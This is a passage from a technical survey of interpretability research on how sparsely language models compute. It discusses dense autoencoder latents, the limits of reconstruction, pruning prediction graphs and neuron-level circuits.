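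The L⁴ network is also far from the limits the theory predicts. It computes twice as many functions as it has neurons. At that ratio, the average-error formula for circuits would allow up to 25% of those functions to be active, but only 2% were. To test whether a shortage of capacity forces mechanisms to stay idle, researchers would have to train a network that is short of capacity.

A more decisive experiment would use several layers with a narrow stream between them, and about ten times as many known circuits as would fit separately. By the formula, roughly 1% of the circuits could then be active at once. Researchers could train separate networks with different numbers of active circuits, from well below this limit to far above it, and repeat the runs with different amounts of weight decay and noise. They would then check how many circuits still worked in each network and whether they could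 delete all the idle ones at once.

If some circuits stopped working once the limit was passed, the capacity argument would apply to trained networks as well as hand-built ones. If nearly all of them kept working, training would have found a denser method than any in the theory, and Gibson's picture would become much more plausible. The experiment would be worth repeating with circuits that share steps, because the last-digit feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests that real mechanisms share parts. A network that learned each shared step once might need far less capacity than the formula implies, and could then have many more circuits active.

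## What densely active autoencoder latents show

Nobody knows in advance which computations to look for in a language model, unlike in a toy network, so researchers must find the model's parts before they can count them. They often look for these parts with a sparse autoencoder, whose training favours latents that are rarely active. Yet some latents fire on 10% to 50% of all tokens. If these latents correspond to something the model does, part of its computation runs on a large share of inputs, whatever the text is about.

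### How often latents fire

Some latents never fire, and others fire on half of all tokens. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) call a latent dead if it hasn't fired in 10 million tokens. Up to 90% of their latents died without measures to prevent it. With those measures, 7% died in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4's activations.

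The average L0 equals the sum of the latents' densities, so the average density is L0 divided by the number of latents. With 16,384 latents and an L0 of 60, it is 0.37%. Individual latents can be far from this average. In the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, one latent linked to tokens starting with "br" fires on 0.6% of tokens, while one linked to tokens starting with "r" fires on 16%.

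The sparsity setting shifts the whole distribution of latent densities. When Gao and colleagues allowed 512 active latents per token in GPT-2 Small, the solutions became dense. With 2,048 latents in total, the average density has to be 25%. GPT-2 Small's residual stream is only 768 numbers wide, and reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches that width, so training does little to favor rare features. The high density therefore isn't evidence that GPT-2 Small itself works densely. Single latents were also worse at identifying known properties of the text, such as its sentiment or language, at this setting.

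A strict sparsity setting, by contrast, can hide dense activity. If only 32 latents may be active at once, no more than 32 can be active on every token. With an average L0 of 60, at most 120 latents can each fire on at least half of all tokens. Such an autoencoder can show that some latents are dense, but not that hundreds of mechanisms are always active, even if they are. Whatever the permitted latents don't capture ends up in the reconstruction error.

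### Retraining without the dense directions

Dense latents might come from the model or from the way researchers train autoencoders. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They trained an autoencoder, removed the space spanned by the directions of all its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left.

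When the space spanned by the dense latents was removed from the activations, a new autoencoder trained on what remained learned almost no dense latents, with either 16,384 or 32,768 latents in total. When the space spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents was removed instead, the new autoencoder still learned dense ones. This suggests that the training procedure doesn't produce dense latents from just any activations. Longer training didn't get rid of them, since their number settled within about the first 100,000 steps.

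This is good evidence that certain directions in the activations vary on a large share of tokens, but it doesn't show that later parts of the model use that variation.

Most of the dense latents also come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's value can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Sun and colleagues measured this pairing with an antipodality score. For each pair of latents, they multiplied the cosine similarity of the encoder weights by the cosine similarity of the decoder directions. A latent's score is its highest product with any other latent, so two similarities of −0.95 give a score of 0.90. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.

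Two identical latents would also score highly, but the researchers found none. An earlier workshop version, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that the two members of a pair never fire together, and that autoencoders trained from different random starting points learn the same dense space but different dense latents within it.

Counting latents is therefore misleading. If the two latents in a pair each fire on a different 40% of tokens, they look like two fairly dense parts but represent a single quantity that is in use on 80% of tokens. Individual latents also change from one training run to the next, so the number of dense directions is a better guide than the number of dense latents.

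### What the dense latents do

Sun and colleagues then used Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and other models, to classify the dense latents in every layer. They used an automatic test for each class:

| Class | What identifies it |
|---|---|
| Position | Its direction tracks the distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence |
| Meaningful word | It fires mainly on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, or mainly on the other words |
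| Context-binding | Steering along it moves the text towards a topic that depends on the context |
| Nullspace | It reads from directions that have almost no direct effect on the next-token scores |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character |
| Principal component | It points along the direction in which the activations vary most |

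Latents for sentence and paragraph position, and for meaningful words, appear mostly in early layers. Context-binding latents appear in the middle layers, and dense alphabet latents appear only in the last layer. All the classes together cover less than half of the dense latents.

Some densely active latents are expected exceptions to the argument that most knowledge is irrelevant to most text. A model needs to track its position in a sentence to judge whether a full stop is due, and latents for meaningful words are often active because such words are common.

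The nullspace latents are the clearest case of a dense latent that affects the output. The model's last step, the unembedding, turns the residual stream into a score for every next token, but some directions in the residual stream hardly change any score. Just before this step, the model divides the whole residual stream vector by a measure of its size. Writing a large value in one of these directions therefore shrinks everything else in the vector.

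Suppose two tokens have scores of 4 and 2, which give them probabilities of 88% and 12%. If the model doubles the vector's size by writing in an ignored direction, the scores fall to 2 and 1 and the probabilities become 73% and 27%. The order stays the same, but the model is less confident.

To test this, Sun and colleagues held the residual stream's component along each nullspace latent's direction constant. Doing this for one pair of latents made the model's predictions noticeably more confident, so the pair normally makes the model less certain. The effect was much smaller when they also froze the divisor at its original value. The pair therefore seems to be a single mechanism that regulates confidence across many kinds of text. Ablating some other nullspace latents barely changed the model's confidence, although those latents may serve another purpose.

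The evidence for context-binding latents is less direct. These latents stay active over long stretches of text, but the topic they track changes from one text to another. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B the start of a text and had it write three continuations, one normally and one while pushing its activations towards each latent in a pair. Another language model judged whether each continuation was closer to passages that had activated the first latent or the second. For the 11 most successful pairs, its verdict was "unclear" in 2% to 5% of cases when the passages came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

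Each pair may work like a variable in a program that holds the current topic. But passages from the same text share names and subject matter with the continuation, so they are easier to compare with it whatever the direction represents. Steering provides stronger evidence, because it often changed the verdict in the intended direction. For two of the pairs, 76.5% and 81.5% of the changes were correct. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the latents might instead represent a general property that is hard to describe.

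If the interpretation is right, the variable is one densely active mechanism. The parts of the model that write a particular topic into it, or read that topic from it, could still be active on few inputs.

### Whether dense latents are artefacts

Other researchers have treated dense latents as a flaw to remove. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025 that the usual L0 penalty depends only on the average density, so training keeps a dense latent whenever it helps reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty. In their experiments, denser latents were also harder to interpret.

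Their alternative adds a term that grows with the square of a latent's density. If f is the density and f₀ is a chosen threshold, each latent costs

f × (1 + f/f₀)

With a threshold of 10%, the new penalty is 0.011 for a latent that fires on 1% of tokens, only slightly more than the L0 penalty of 0.01. For a latent that fires on 50% of tokens, it is 3 instead of 0.5. Smith and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of a larger Gemma 2 model. The new penalty removed nearly all the dense latents, and reconstruction was only slightly worse at the same L0.

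An autoencoder can also lower this penalty by splitting dense latents into many sparse ones, so the disappearance of dense latents doesn't show that they weren't needed. A latent that fires on 40% of tokens adds 2.0 to the penalty. If 40 latents that each fire on 1% of tokens replace it, they add only 0.44 in total, but the average number of latents active per token (L0) stays the same.

Smith and colleagues are unsure whether to remove dense latents at all. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of their report about penalizing these latents, suggested that they might be the axes of a space that the model really uses densely. Splitting them could then raise interpretability scores while making the description less faithful to the model. One of the researchers replied that something like this was quite plausible.

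The two sets of results are compatible because how often a latent is active depends partly on how the autoencoder divides up the space. The activations can contain densely varying directions, as the retraining experiment indicates, even if an autoencoder can describe them with latents that are each rarely active.

The evidence of an artefact is stronger for the direction of greatest variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten models in which this direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. A few extremely large activations cause this concentration of variance. An autoencoder can represent the direction with one latent that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose components in other directions cancel out.

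For example, suppose an autoencoder has to reconstruct the vector (12, 0). It can use one latent pointing along (1, 0) with a value of 12, or two latents pointing along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) with values of 10 each. The training objective of a TopK autoencoder doesn't favor the first solution as long as both fit within the limit on active latents. A penalty on the sum of the values would favor it, since 12 is less than 20.

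In three of the models, TopK autoencoders used about 63 of their 64 active latents to represent this one direction whenever a token had massive activations. An L0 of 64 on those tokens is therefore almost useless for estimating how many mechanisms are active. The latents involved also differed between training runs, unlike the few that pointed almost exactly along the main direction.

These latents can look very important under ablation. In the example, removing one of the two latents leaves (6, 8), which adds a large error in a direction where the original vector was zero. Delisle and Tan tested this in four models by removing only the part of each latent's contribution that lay outside the main direction. On average, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latent. Much of the apparent importance therefore came from disturbing the autoencoder's cancellation, which isn't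 evidence that the model uses the latent as a separate part.

Some latents along the main direction are not fragments of this kind. In Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues consistently found a pair of latents pointing in opposite directions along it, and Delisle and Tan also found two closely aligned latents. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of autoencoder and found a similar latent that fired on 20% of tokens and had no recognizable meaning. Such latents seem to reflect a real direction, but its large variance is weak evidence of what the model does with it.

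### Sparse latents in random networks

There is a similar doubt about the sparse latents, which might reflect the text or the method instead of anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia language models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the trained models and on versions with random weights. As a control, they replaced each token's input vector with new random numbers every time the token appeared, so that the input had no consistent structure.

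For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 latents and then used the descriptions to predict where those latents would fire. In the larger models, the predictions scored similarly for trained and random weights, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction quality was also often similar. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in the smallest models.

Interpretable sparse latents can't by themselves show that a trained network uses few mechanisms per input, because they also appear in networks with random weights, which haven't learned any mechanisms. The number of active latents can't show this either, because Heap and colleagues fixed it at 32 for every version, trained or random.

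The sparsity could have two sources. Text may already be sparse, since any particular word is rare, and a random network may preserve that sparsity. Alternatively, random layers may make their inputs sparser. In the control, where tokens no longer had fixed vectors, the interpretability scores collapsed, which favours the first explanation for those scores.

Training did change what the latents represented. In random networks, a latent tended to fire on one or a few different tokens. In trained networks, latents in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties.

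The difference between trained and randomly initialized models is much larger when researchers know what to look for. Shi and colleagues describe a study of a model trained on chess moves, where researchers could check for the positions of the pieces. Autoencoder latents from the trained model reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for a randomly initialized model. Autoencoders can therefore find learned structure, but a high interpretability score doesn't establish that they have.

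An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even if few of its latents match the features that make them up. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which Shi and colleagues summarize, describes an experiment that trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents on artificial activations built from 3,200 known feature directions. Two types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three of the directions. When some features were much more common than others, these two types recovered 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most common. Some other types did much better. An autoencoder's latents may therefore overrepresent common features, which would make a model look denser than it is.

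### What autoencoders leave out

If a model had more always-active mechanisms than an autoencoder's limit on active latents allowed, the reconstruction would miss some of their effects. Reconstructions do miss a substantial amount. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their 16-million-latent autoencoder, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

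Adding more latents doesn't seem to solve this. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 autoencoders. As the number of latents grows, the error approaches a floor of

exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

where k is the number of active latents and an error of 1 means doing no better than always guessing the average. The floor is about 0.20 for 32 active latents and 0.18 for 128, so quadrupling the number of active latents lowers it by only about 11%. The formula can't be exact, because with unlimited latents an autoencoder could simply store every possible vector. But over the range they tested, it fits better than one without a floor. They suggest that the floor may come from other kinds of structure in the activations, including noise.

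*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses a simple model to show why dense signals would be hard to capture. Activations vary along many perpendicular directions at once, and the autoencoder keeps only the largest components. If the variation is spread evenly over 1,000 directions and is normally distributed, the 50 largest components contain about 28% of the variance, and the other 72% becomes error. If the signal always lay along a single direction, one latent could capture all of it.

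*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear function of the activations could often predict about half of the error, so a large part of it isn't random. Larger autoencoders also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

The rest of the error, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear, behaved differently. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as autoencoders gained more latents, but it shrank when more latents could be active at once. We would expect this if part of the error came from many small signals present together, but noise would produce a similar pattern. New autoencoders trained on the nonlinear error had worse reconstructions and less interpretable latents than those trained on the linear part.

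Both parts affect the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, but this doesn't show how many mechanisms the error contains. Part of the error comes from rare features that the autoencoder had no room to learn. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) trained autoencoders only on medical text and explained up to 20% more variance. A model with many rare mechanisms would leave this kind of error even if it used only a few of them on each input.

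More recent measurements also show the error falling slowly. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the residual error for Gemma 3 1B fell by only about 15% with each doubling of active latents, from 0.277 with 32 to 0.234 with 64 and 0.201 with 128. The paper treats these errors as small enough to justify assuming sparsity. But in the earlier example where perpendicular contributions shrink as 1/k, each doubling would remove half of the squared error. The measured activations therefore seem to have an even longer tail, unless the autoencoders are bad at finding the right directions.

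Standard scores can overstate how much an autoencoder captures. Delisle and Tan trained an autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance in the model's activations, but almost 99.9% of the variance lay along one direction. The autoencoder missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Across the models they tested, autoencoders with 64 active latents missed between 12% and 33% of this remaining variance.

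### How many always-active mechanisms fit the claim

A dense latent may be one mechanism that is always in use, so it isn't automatically a counterexample to per-input sparsity. The relevant measure is the share of all latents that are dense. Sun and colleagues found 21 dense alphabet latents in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, 20% of the dense latents there. The layer therefore has about 105 dense latents, or 0.6% of the autoencoder's 16,384.

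If each of these dense latents fires on 10% to 50% of tokens, between 10 and 53 of them are active on an average token. That could be a large part of the average L0, as the 50 common mechanisms were in the invented network. If all the dense latents formed opposite pairs, they would represent only about 50 separate quantities. The last two layers have more dense latents than the middle ones, so this isn't a low estimate for a typical layer.

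If 50 of a network's 10,000 mechanisms were always active, they would make up 0.5% of the total, which is easily consistent with the claim that networks use only a few mechanisms on each input. If 500 were always active, every input would use at least 5%, more than twice the 2.1% that Bushnaq and colleagues report for their whole decomposition. If 2,000 were always active, every input would use at least 20%, and the claim would be false by most standards.

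Counting dense latents could overestimate how many mechanisms a model uses on each input. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are mixtures of several sparse features. Others may represent variation that the model doesn't use. Shi and colleagues describe an autoencoder that assigned 593 latents to the direction of greatest variance. Replacing the activations along that direction with values from other inputs didn't change the model's behaviour after the first token. An autoencoder trained to preserve the model's output assigned only two latents to the same direction.

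They also describe an experiment that separated the activations for a concept into two parts, one of which contained only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping this smaller part for the matching part of another concept put the second concept among the model's top five answers 59% of the time. Swapping the remaining part did so only 5% of the time. These results come from one company's unreleased models and have no known replication, but they show that variance can be a poor guide to what a model uses on a task.

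The number could also be much higher, because an autoencoder with an L0 of 60 cannot have hundreds of always-active latents. One test would be to extend Delisle and Tan's method to more directions. They removed only the direction of greatest variance from the activations, trained the autoencoder on the rest, and added the direction back afterwards, so it did not use up any active latents. The error in the other directions fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested.

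Researchers could do the same with the 50 or 500 directions that vary on the most tokens. If the remaining error fell sharply after the first few dozen, a small set of always-active signals would explain much of what autoencoders miss. If it kept falling through several hundred, and fixing those directions at their average values made predictions worse on most tokens, the model would be using far more mechanisms at once than the latents suggest.

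## How much of a language model one prediction needs

Researchers can avoid an autoencoder's limit on active latents by working with the model's own parts. For a given input, they keep some parts, switch off all the others at once, and measure how much of the original output remains.

### A graph of one prediction

A group at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona ran this kind of test twice in 2026 and drew opposite conclusions. In January, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues tested 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters and concluded that language models generally compute densely (*Sparse or Dense?*). In May, Kervadec and colleagues tested 10 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and reported "pervasive sparsity". Each study used 5,000 short pieces of Wikipedia text, and several models, including OLMo2-7B, appear in both.

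Both studies describe a model's computation on a text as a graph. Each node is the residual stream at one token position, either after an attention block or after an MLP block. Each edge adds a vector to a node. An attention edge adds the vector that one head copies from one position to another, an MLP edge adds the entire output of an MLP block at one position, and a residual edge carries the stream forward unchanged. Both studies remove an edge by replacing its vector with zeros.

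For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads that reads 100 tokens, the graph has 5,022,103 edges, made up of 5,012,800 attention edges, 6,202 residual edges and 3,101 MLP edges. Almost all are attention edges because each position can attend to itself and to every earlier position. This gives 5,050 pairs per head in every layer except the last, where only the final position affects the prediction.

The researchers compare the subgraph's prediction with the full model's using the total variation distance. They take the absolute difference between the two probabilities for every possible next token, add up these differences and halve the sum. Suppose the full model gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, while the subgraph gives them 70%, 10% and 20%. The differences are 10, 20 and 10 points, so the distance is 0.2, which means a fifth of the probability has moved between tokens even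 though the most likely token is the same.

### Why the two studies disagree

Nobody can try every possible subgraph, so both studies ranked edges by size, meaning the sum of the absolute values in the vector each edge carries. In January, the researchers set a threshold and worked backwards from the final node. They kept every incoming edge above the threshold, then did the same at the nodes those edges came from. They did this at 15 thresholds. The error fell roughly linearly as the subgraph grew, and recovering the most likely token in OLMo2-7B took about 30% of the edges.

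A single threshold works badly if some layers write much larger vectors than others. For example, a late node's incoming edges might have sizes 100, 50 and 10, while an early node's have sizes 1, 0.5 and 0.01. Any threshold low enough to include the early node's two main edges also includes all three late edges, even the least important one. In a graph with millions of edges, lowering the threshold adds many minor edges to the subgraph in some places before it adds the major ones in others.

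In May, the researchers divided each edge's size by the total size of all the edges into the same node. The late edges in the example then score 0.63, 0.31 and 0.06, and the early ones score 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01. They also replaced the threshold with a best-first search. The search lists the edges into the final node, takes the one with the highest score, and adds the edges into that edge's source node to the list. It repeats this until it has taken a fixed number of edges. With a limit of four, it would choose the two main edges at each node in the example, provided it had already reached both nodes. The researchers tried 26 limits, 16 of them below 1% of the graph.

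With this method, about 0.1% of the edges recovered the most likely token. A subgraph with 1% of the edges reproduced the top 40% to 60% of the probability. Beyond that, each additional share of the probability multiplied the number of edges required. The number of edges grows in the same way in the network whose contributions fall as 1/k.

The finer grid can't explain the change by itself, since the January subgraphs needed about 300 times as many edges for a similar result. The texts were also longer in May, averaging 40 words instead of 20. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of attention edges, so the same number of useful edges makes up about a quarter of its earlier share. That leaves a factor of about 75, which must come mostly from the new scores and the new search. The straight line in January was therefore largely a result of ranking the edges badly.

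The May results are also only upper limits, as Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge, because a better search might find smaller subgraphs. For example, their method scores edges locally, so an edge that dominates its own node gets a high score even if that node hardly affects the prediction.

The two studies mostly agree about the less likely tokens. The January paper notes that aggressive pruning often preserves the top token but flattens the rest of the distribution, and the May paper finds that reproducing the rest takes far more edges than reproducing the top token. Neither paper supports the claim that a tiny subgraph can reproduce everything a model predicts.

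The averages also hide large differences between inputs. In the January study, a small subgraph was almost perfect for some texts, while others needed nearly the whole graph. In both studies, models tended to need more edges when they were less certain and when the predicted word was rare. Different models also tended to need more edges on the same texts, with an average correlation of 0.52 in the May study. A low average could therefore come partly from the many easy tokens in ordinary text.

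### What 0.1% of the edges contains

A subgraph with 0.1% of the edges can use far more than 0.1% of the model. In the May study, about half of the edges in the smallest adequate subgraph were attention edges, 30% were residual edges and 20% were MLP edges. With that mix, 0.1% of the 100-token graph would include about 1,000 of its 3,101 MLP edges, or a third, but only 0.05% of its attention edges. For a text half as long, which is closer to those in the study, the MLP share would be about a sixth.

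Different edges can also use the same weights, so a subgraph's share of the edges can be much smaller than its share of the weights. The model in the example has 1,024 heads. A subgraph with one edge from each head would contain only 0.02% of the graph's edges but would use every head.

The MLP edges are the largest obstacle to counting mechanisms. Each MLP block in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, and a subgraph includes either all of them or none. A block's output is one edge, however many mechanisms the block uses on a token. The two studies can show which blocks and heads a prediction needs, but not how many mechanisms act inside the blocks.

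Much of the small subgraph also stays the same from one text to another. For two random texts, about half of the components in at least one subgraph were in both, so two subgraphs of equal size would share about two thirds of their components. Each component is a whole head, MLP block or residual connection, so the same component could still do different things on different texts. But this overlap gives little support to the idea that the model uses a separate, specialized set of components for each input.

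### Two hundred neurons for one verb

Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B incomplete sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars" and measured how much higher it scored a plural verb than a singular one. They ranked the MLP neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four templates, with each pair differing only in whether one noun was singular or plural. They kept the highest-ranked neurons, fixed the rest at their average values, and tested the model on 40 new pairs.

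About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the preference, and fixing only those 200 removed nearly all of it. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons at each token position, so 200 is about 0.04% of them. The true share is even smaller, because the researchers counted the same neuron separately at each position.

The result depends on choosing the units and the ranking method well. The hundredfold difference between counting neurons and counting the coordinates of the MLP output also appeared in Gemma 2 2B. With a standard ranking method, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder latents. A method that treats each nonlinear step as a fixed multiplier for the given input closed that gap. As in the Barcelona studies, better ranking made the same model look sparser.

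### What a comparison of two prompts hides

The test on pairs of sentences leaves out mechanisms that the model uses in the same way for both. To continue either "The parent" or "The parents" with a verb, a model has to detect that the text is English and that a verb is due. Arora and colleagues scored each neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between the two sentences by its effect on the verb preference. A neuron with an activation of 5 on both sentences therefore scores zero, however much the preference depends on it.

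The unpaired test addresses this by comparing each activation with zero instead of with its value on the other sentence. If each unit of activation adds 0.2 to the preference for the plural, the neuron with an activation of 5 scores 1. Circuits of neurons were still considerably smaller than circuits built from the other units the researchers compared, so the advantage of neurons doesn't depend on matched pairs. But the figure of about 200 comes from the paired test.

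Even the unpaired test measures the score of one verb form minus the score of the other. This difference leaves out whatever leads the model to predict a verb at all, just as the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John" leaves out whatever leads it to predict a name. The 200 neurons therefore explain only why the model chooses one verb form over the other.

Another of their experiments comes closer to a whole prediction. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they traced what contributed to the combined score of the five most likely answers, without a second prompt for comparison. They found 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the total. One of these neurons responds to mentions of state capitals. Changing its strength could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of a set of 50 similar questions.

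The 257 neurons are only those whose contributions exceeded a cutoff, so others may have contributed too. A thousand neurons that each contributed 0.1% could account for the entire total without any of them appearing in the circuit. The researchers strengthened and weakened groups of neurons, which shows that those groups matter but doesn't rule out a role for other neurons.

### Replacing parts with zeros or averages

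The Barcelona studies replaced removed parts with zeros, while Arora and colleagues mainly used averages. A part can look necessary when replaced with zeros but unnecessary when replaced with an average, as with a head that adds the same vector to every text.

The result also depends on which texts the average comes from. The following invented neurons both contribute 4 on every sentence in a test of verbs, but behave differently on other text:

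| Neuron | Removed by zero | Removed by average over test sentences | Removed by average over ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes 0.2 on average in ordinary text | 4 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Contributes 4 on every text | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The first neuron has a particular effect on sentences that are about to need a verb, so it should count as acting on them. Replacing its value with an average over the test sentences doesn't reveal that effect. The second neuron makes the same contribution whatever the input, so it could be part of a constant. Of these replacements, only an average over ordinary text distinguishes the two neurons.

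Arora and colleagues repeated the unpaired test with zeros, and neurons still gave the smallest circuits. This supports their choice of units, but the count of 200 is probably still too low for a whole prediction. Kervadec and colleagues tried a gentler way of removing attention edges, in which the remaining edges make up for the lost attention, and got results consistent with their main ones. Their counts are probably too high because they didn't use averages, which they left for future work because of the technical difficulty.

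### Skipping neurons on each token

Engineers have measured how many neurons a token needs because a model runs faster if it can skip the rest. In *Deja Vu*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran each input twice through models from the OPT family, which have up to 175 billion parameters. They recorded which attention heads and neurons produced large outputs in the first pass, then used only those in the second. On average, they could skip up to 80% of the heads and 95% of the neurons and still get similar predictions and task performance. Different inputs needed different parts, so the skipped parts weren't simply useless.

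These figures don't apply to most current models. OPT uses ReLU, and skipping a ReLU neuron that outputs zero changes nothing. Current models mostly use gated neurons, which multiply two numbers. One of them, the gate, has passed through a smooth function that brings very negative values close to zero. The product is often small but rarely zero, so skipping a neuron nearly always causes some error.

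Szatkowski and colleagues measured how many gated neurons a model can do without. In each MLP block, they kept the largest activations until these made up a chosen share of the total, then set the rest to zero. They increased the number of zeros until average accuracy on nine tasks fell by 1%. The results for some of their models were:

| Model | Neurons per layer | Removable in the base model | Removable after instruction tuning |
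|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | 44% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 52% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 74% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 27,648 | 66% | 69% |

Larger models can usually do without a larger share of their neurons, but they still use more neurons in total. The base version of Gemma 3 1B keeps about 89,000 neurons per token across its layers, and the 27B version keeps about 345,000. If this pattern continues, even larger models will use a smaller share of their neurons, but a complete explanation of one output will be longer. Alex Gibson's objection is mainly about the length of the explanation.

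The removable share also varies a lot between tasks. Accuracy is a lenient test because a model can still choose the right answer when many of its other probabilities have changed. In *Prox*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead measured perplexity, which depends on the probability the model gives to the actual next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. They calculated every neuron's exact value, then dropped the 70% with the smallest values. In most of the models, perplexity rose by less than 3%.

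Their measurements also show why there is no obvious cutoff. In a layer of Qwen3-8B, the neurons' values form a sharp peak around zero with long tails on both sides. Many neurons are almost inactive and a few are very active, with no gap between the two groups.

The neurons a model needs seem to change with the input. *ExpertWeaver* (2026) reports that choosing half of LLaMA3-8B's neurons afresh for each input works better than two standard methods of permanently deleting half of its weights. The comparison isn't exact, because those methods delete individual weights instead of whole neurons. But if the model needed only the same half of its neurons on every input, choosing them afresh would have no advantage over permanently deleting the others.

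Mixture-of-experts models are sparser still. The Qwen model that sends each token to 8 of 128 experts runs only 6.25% of them. Szatkowski and colleagues found that the model can also do without many of the neurons in the experts it runs. If it can do without half of them, only about 3% of a layer's MLP neurons matter to a token. The model's designers set the limit on experts, but unlike the limit on latents in an autoencoder, it is a real property of the computation, because an expert that doesn't run can't affect the output.

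### What a model can learn to do without

A model can skip many more of its neurons if it is retrained to do so. Yin and Li (2026), in *SGA-Sparse*, compared methods that skip 75% or 85% of the neurons in Llama models. Without retraining, every method lowered average accuracy on eight tasks by more than 10 points. The best of them lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 67.7% to 57.0% when skipping 75% of neurons, and to 44.8% when skipping 85%. After training on about 30 billion tokens with the same shares of neurons skipped, the model scored 66.0% and 65.0%, respectively.

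The losses without retraining overstate how many neurons the original models need. To save time, these methods select which neurons to skip before computing every neuron's exact value. One of them uses only the gate, so it would keep a neuron whose gate is 2 and other factor is 1 over a neuron whose gate is 0.1 and other factor is 50, even though the second neuron has the larger product. The experiment in *Prox* gives a better estimate because it ranks neurons by the product.

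The retrained models show that a language model can work with few active neurons, but not that ordinary training produces such a model or that the originals used only 15% of their neurons. Retraining changed how the models worked. In the 3-billion-parameter model at 85% sparsity, choosing neurons by their gates was at first 9.8 points worse than choosing them by the other factor. After retraining on 10 billion tokens, it was 1.5 points better.

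Accuracy may also understate what the model loses. At 85% sparsity, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell only 2.7 points, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.2 to 8.1. Some of that increase may come from the new training data rather than the missing neurons. The increase still fits the pattern in the Barcelona studies, where the top answer was much easier to preserve than the rest of the distribution.

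### From neurons to mechanisms

Two of these studies counted neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and their results differ by a factor of about 1,000. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve a preference between two verb forms, but the model needed about 220,000 per token to keep 99% of its accuracy on nine tasks. A whole prediction probably needs a number between the two, because the first figure leaves out everything that the test sentences have in common, and the second includes neurons that matter only because the researchers used the same simple rule in every layer.

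For an unmodified model with gated neurons, the best general upper limit from these experiments is the 30% in *Prox*. *Prox* ranks neurons by their activations and doesn't account for their output weights. A neuron with an activation of 1 and large output weights can affect the residual stream more than one with an activation of 2 and small weights, so a better ranking might get the same perplexity with 20% or 10% of the neurons. None of these experiments shows whether 1% would be enough.

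These limits apply to what a prediction needs. If the model has redundant paths, more of it may affect the prediction than is needed. Kervadec and colleagues partly checked for this by removing the small subgraph's attention and MLP edges and keeping everything else. Once they removed more than about 0.01% of the graph, the prediction changed drastically. So the rest of the model can't replace the small subgraph, but parts of it may also have been doing the same work.

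The share of neurons can also differ greatly from the share of mechanisms. Suppose each mechanism uses five neurons chosen at random and works only if all five are available. If a token needs 30% of the neurons, only about 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of the mechanisms can work. If each mechanism has one neuron to itself, the share is 30%. It could be higher if the neurons the token needs are each part of many mechanisms and the others are part of few. The measurements rule out a model in which every neuron matters to every token, but they fit both a model that uses a tiny share of its mechanisms and one that uses a third of them.

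Counting units smaller than neurons would narrow this range. Each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has 12,288 weights, and keeping the neuron means keeping all of them, even if predicting the token requires only the few hundred that belong to one mechanism. Researchers have to divide up the weights themselves to find out how many of them matter.

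## Whether the unused weights can really be removed

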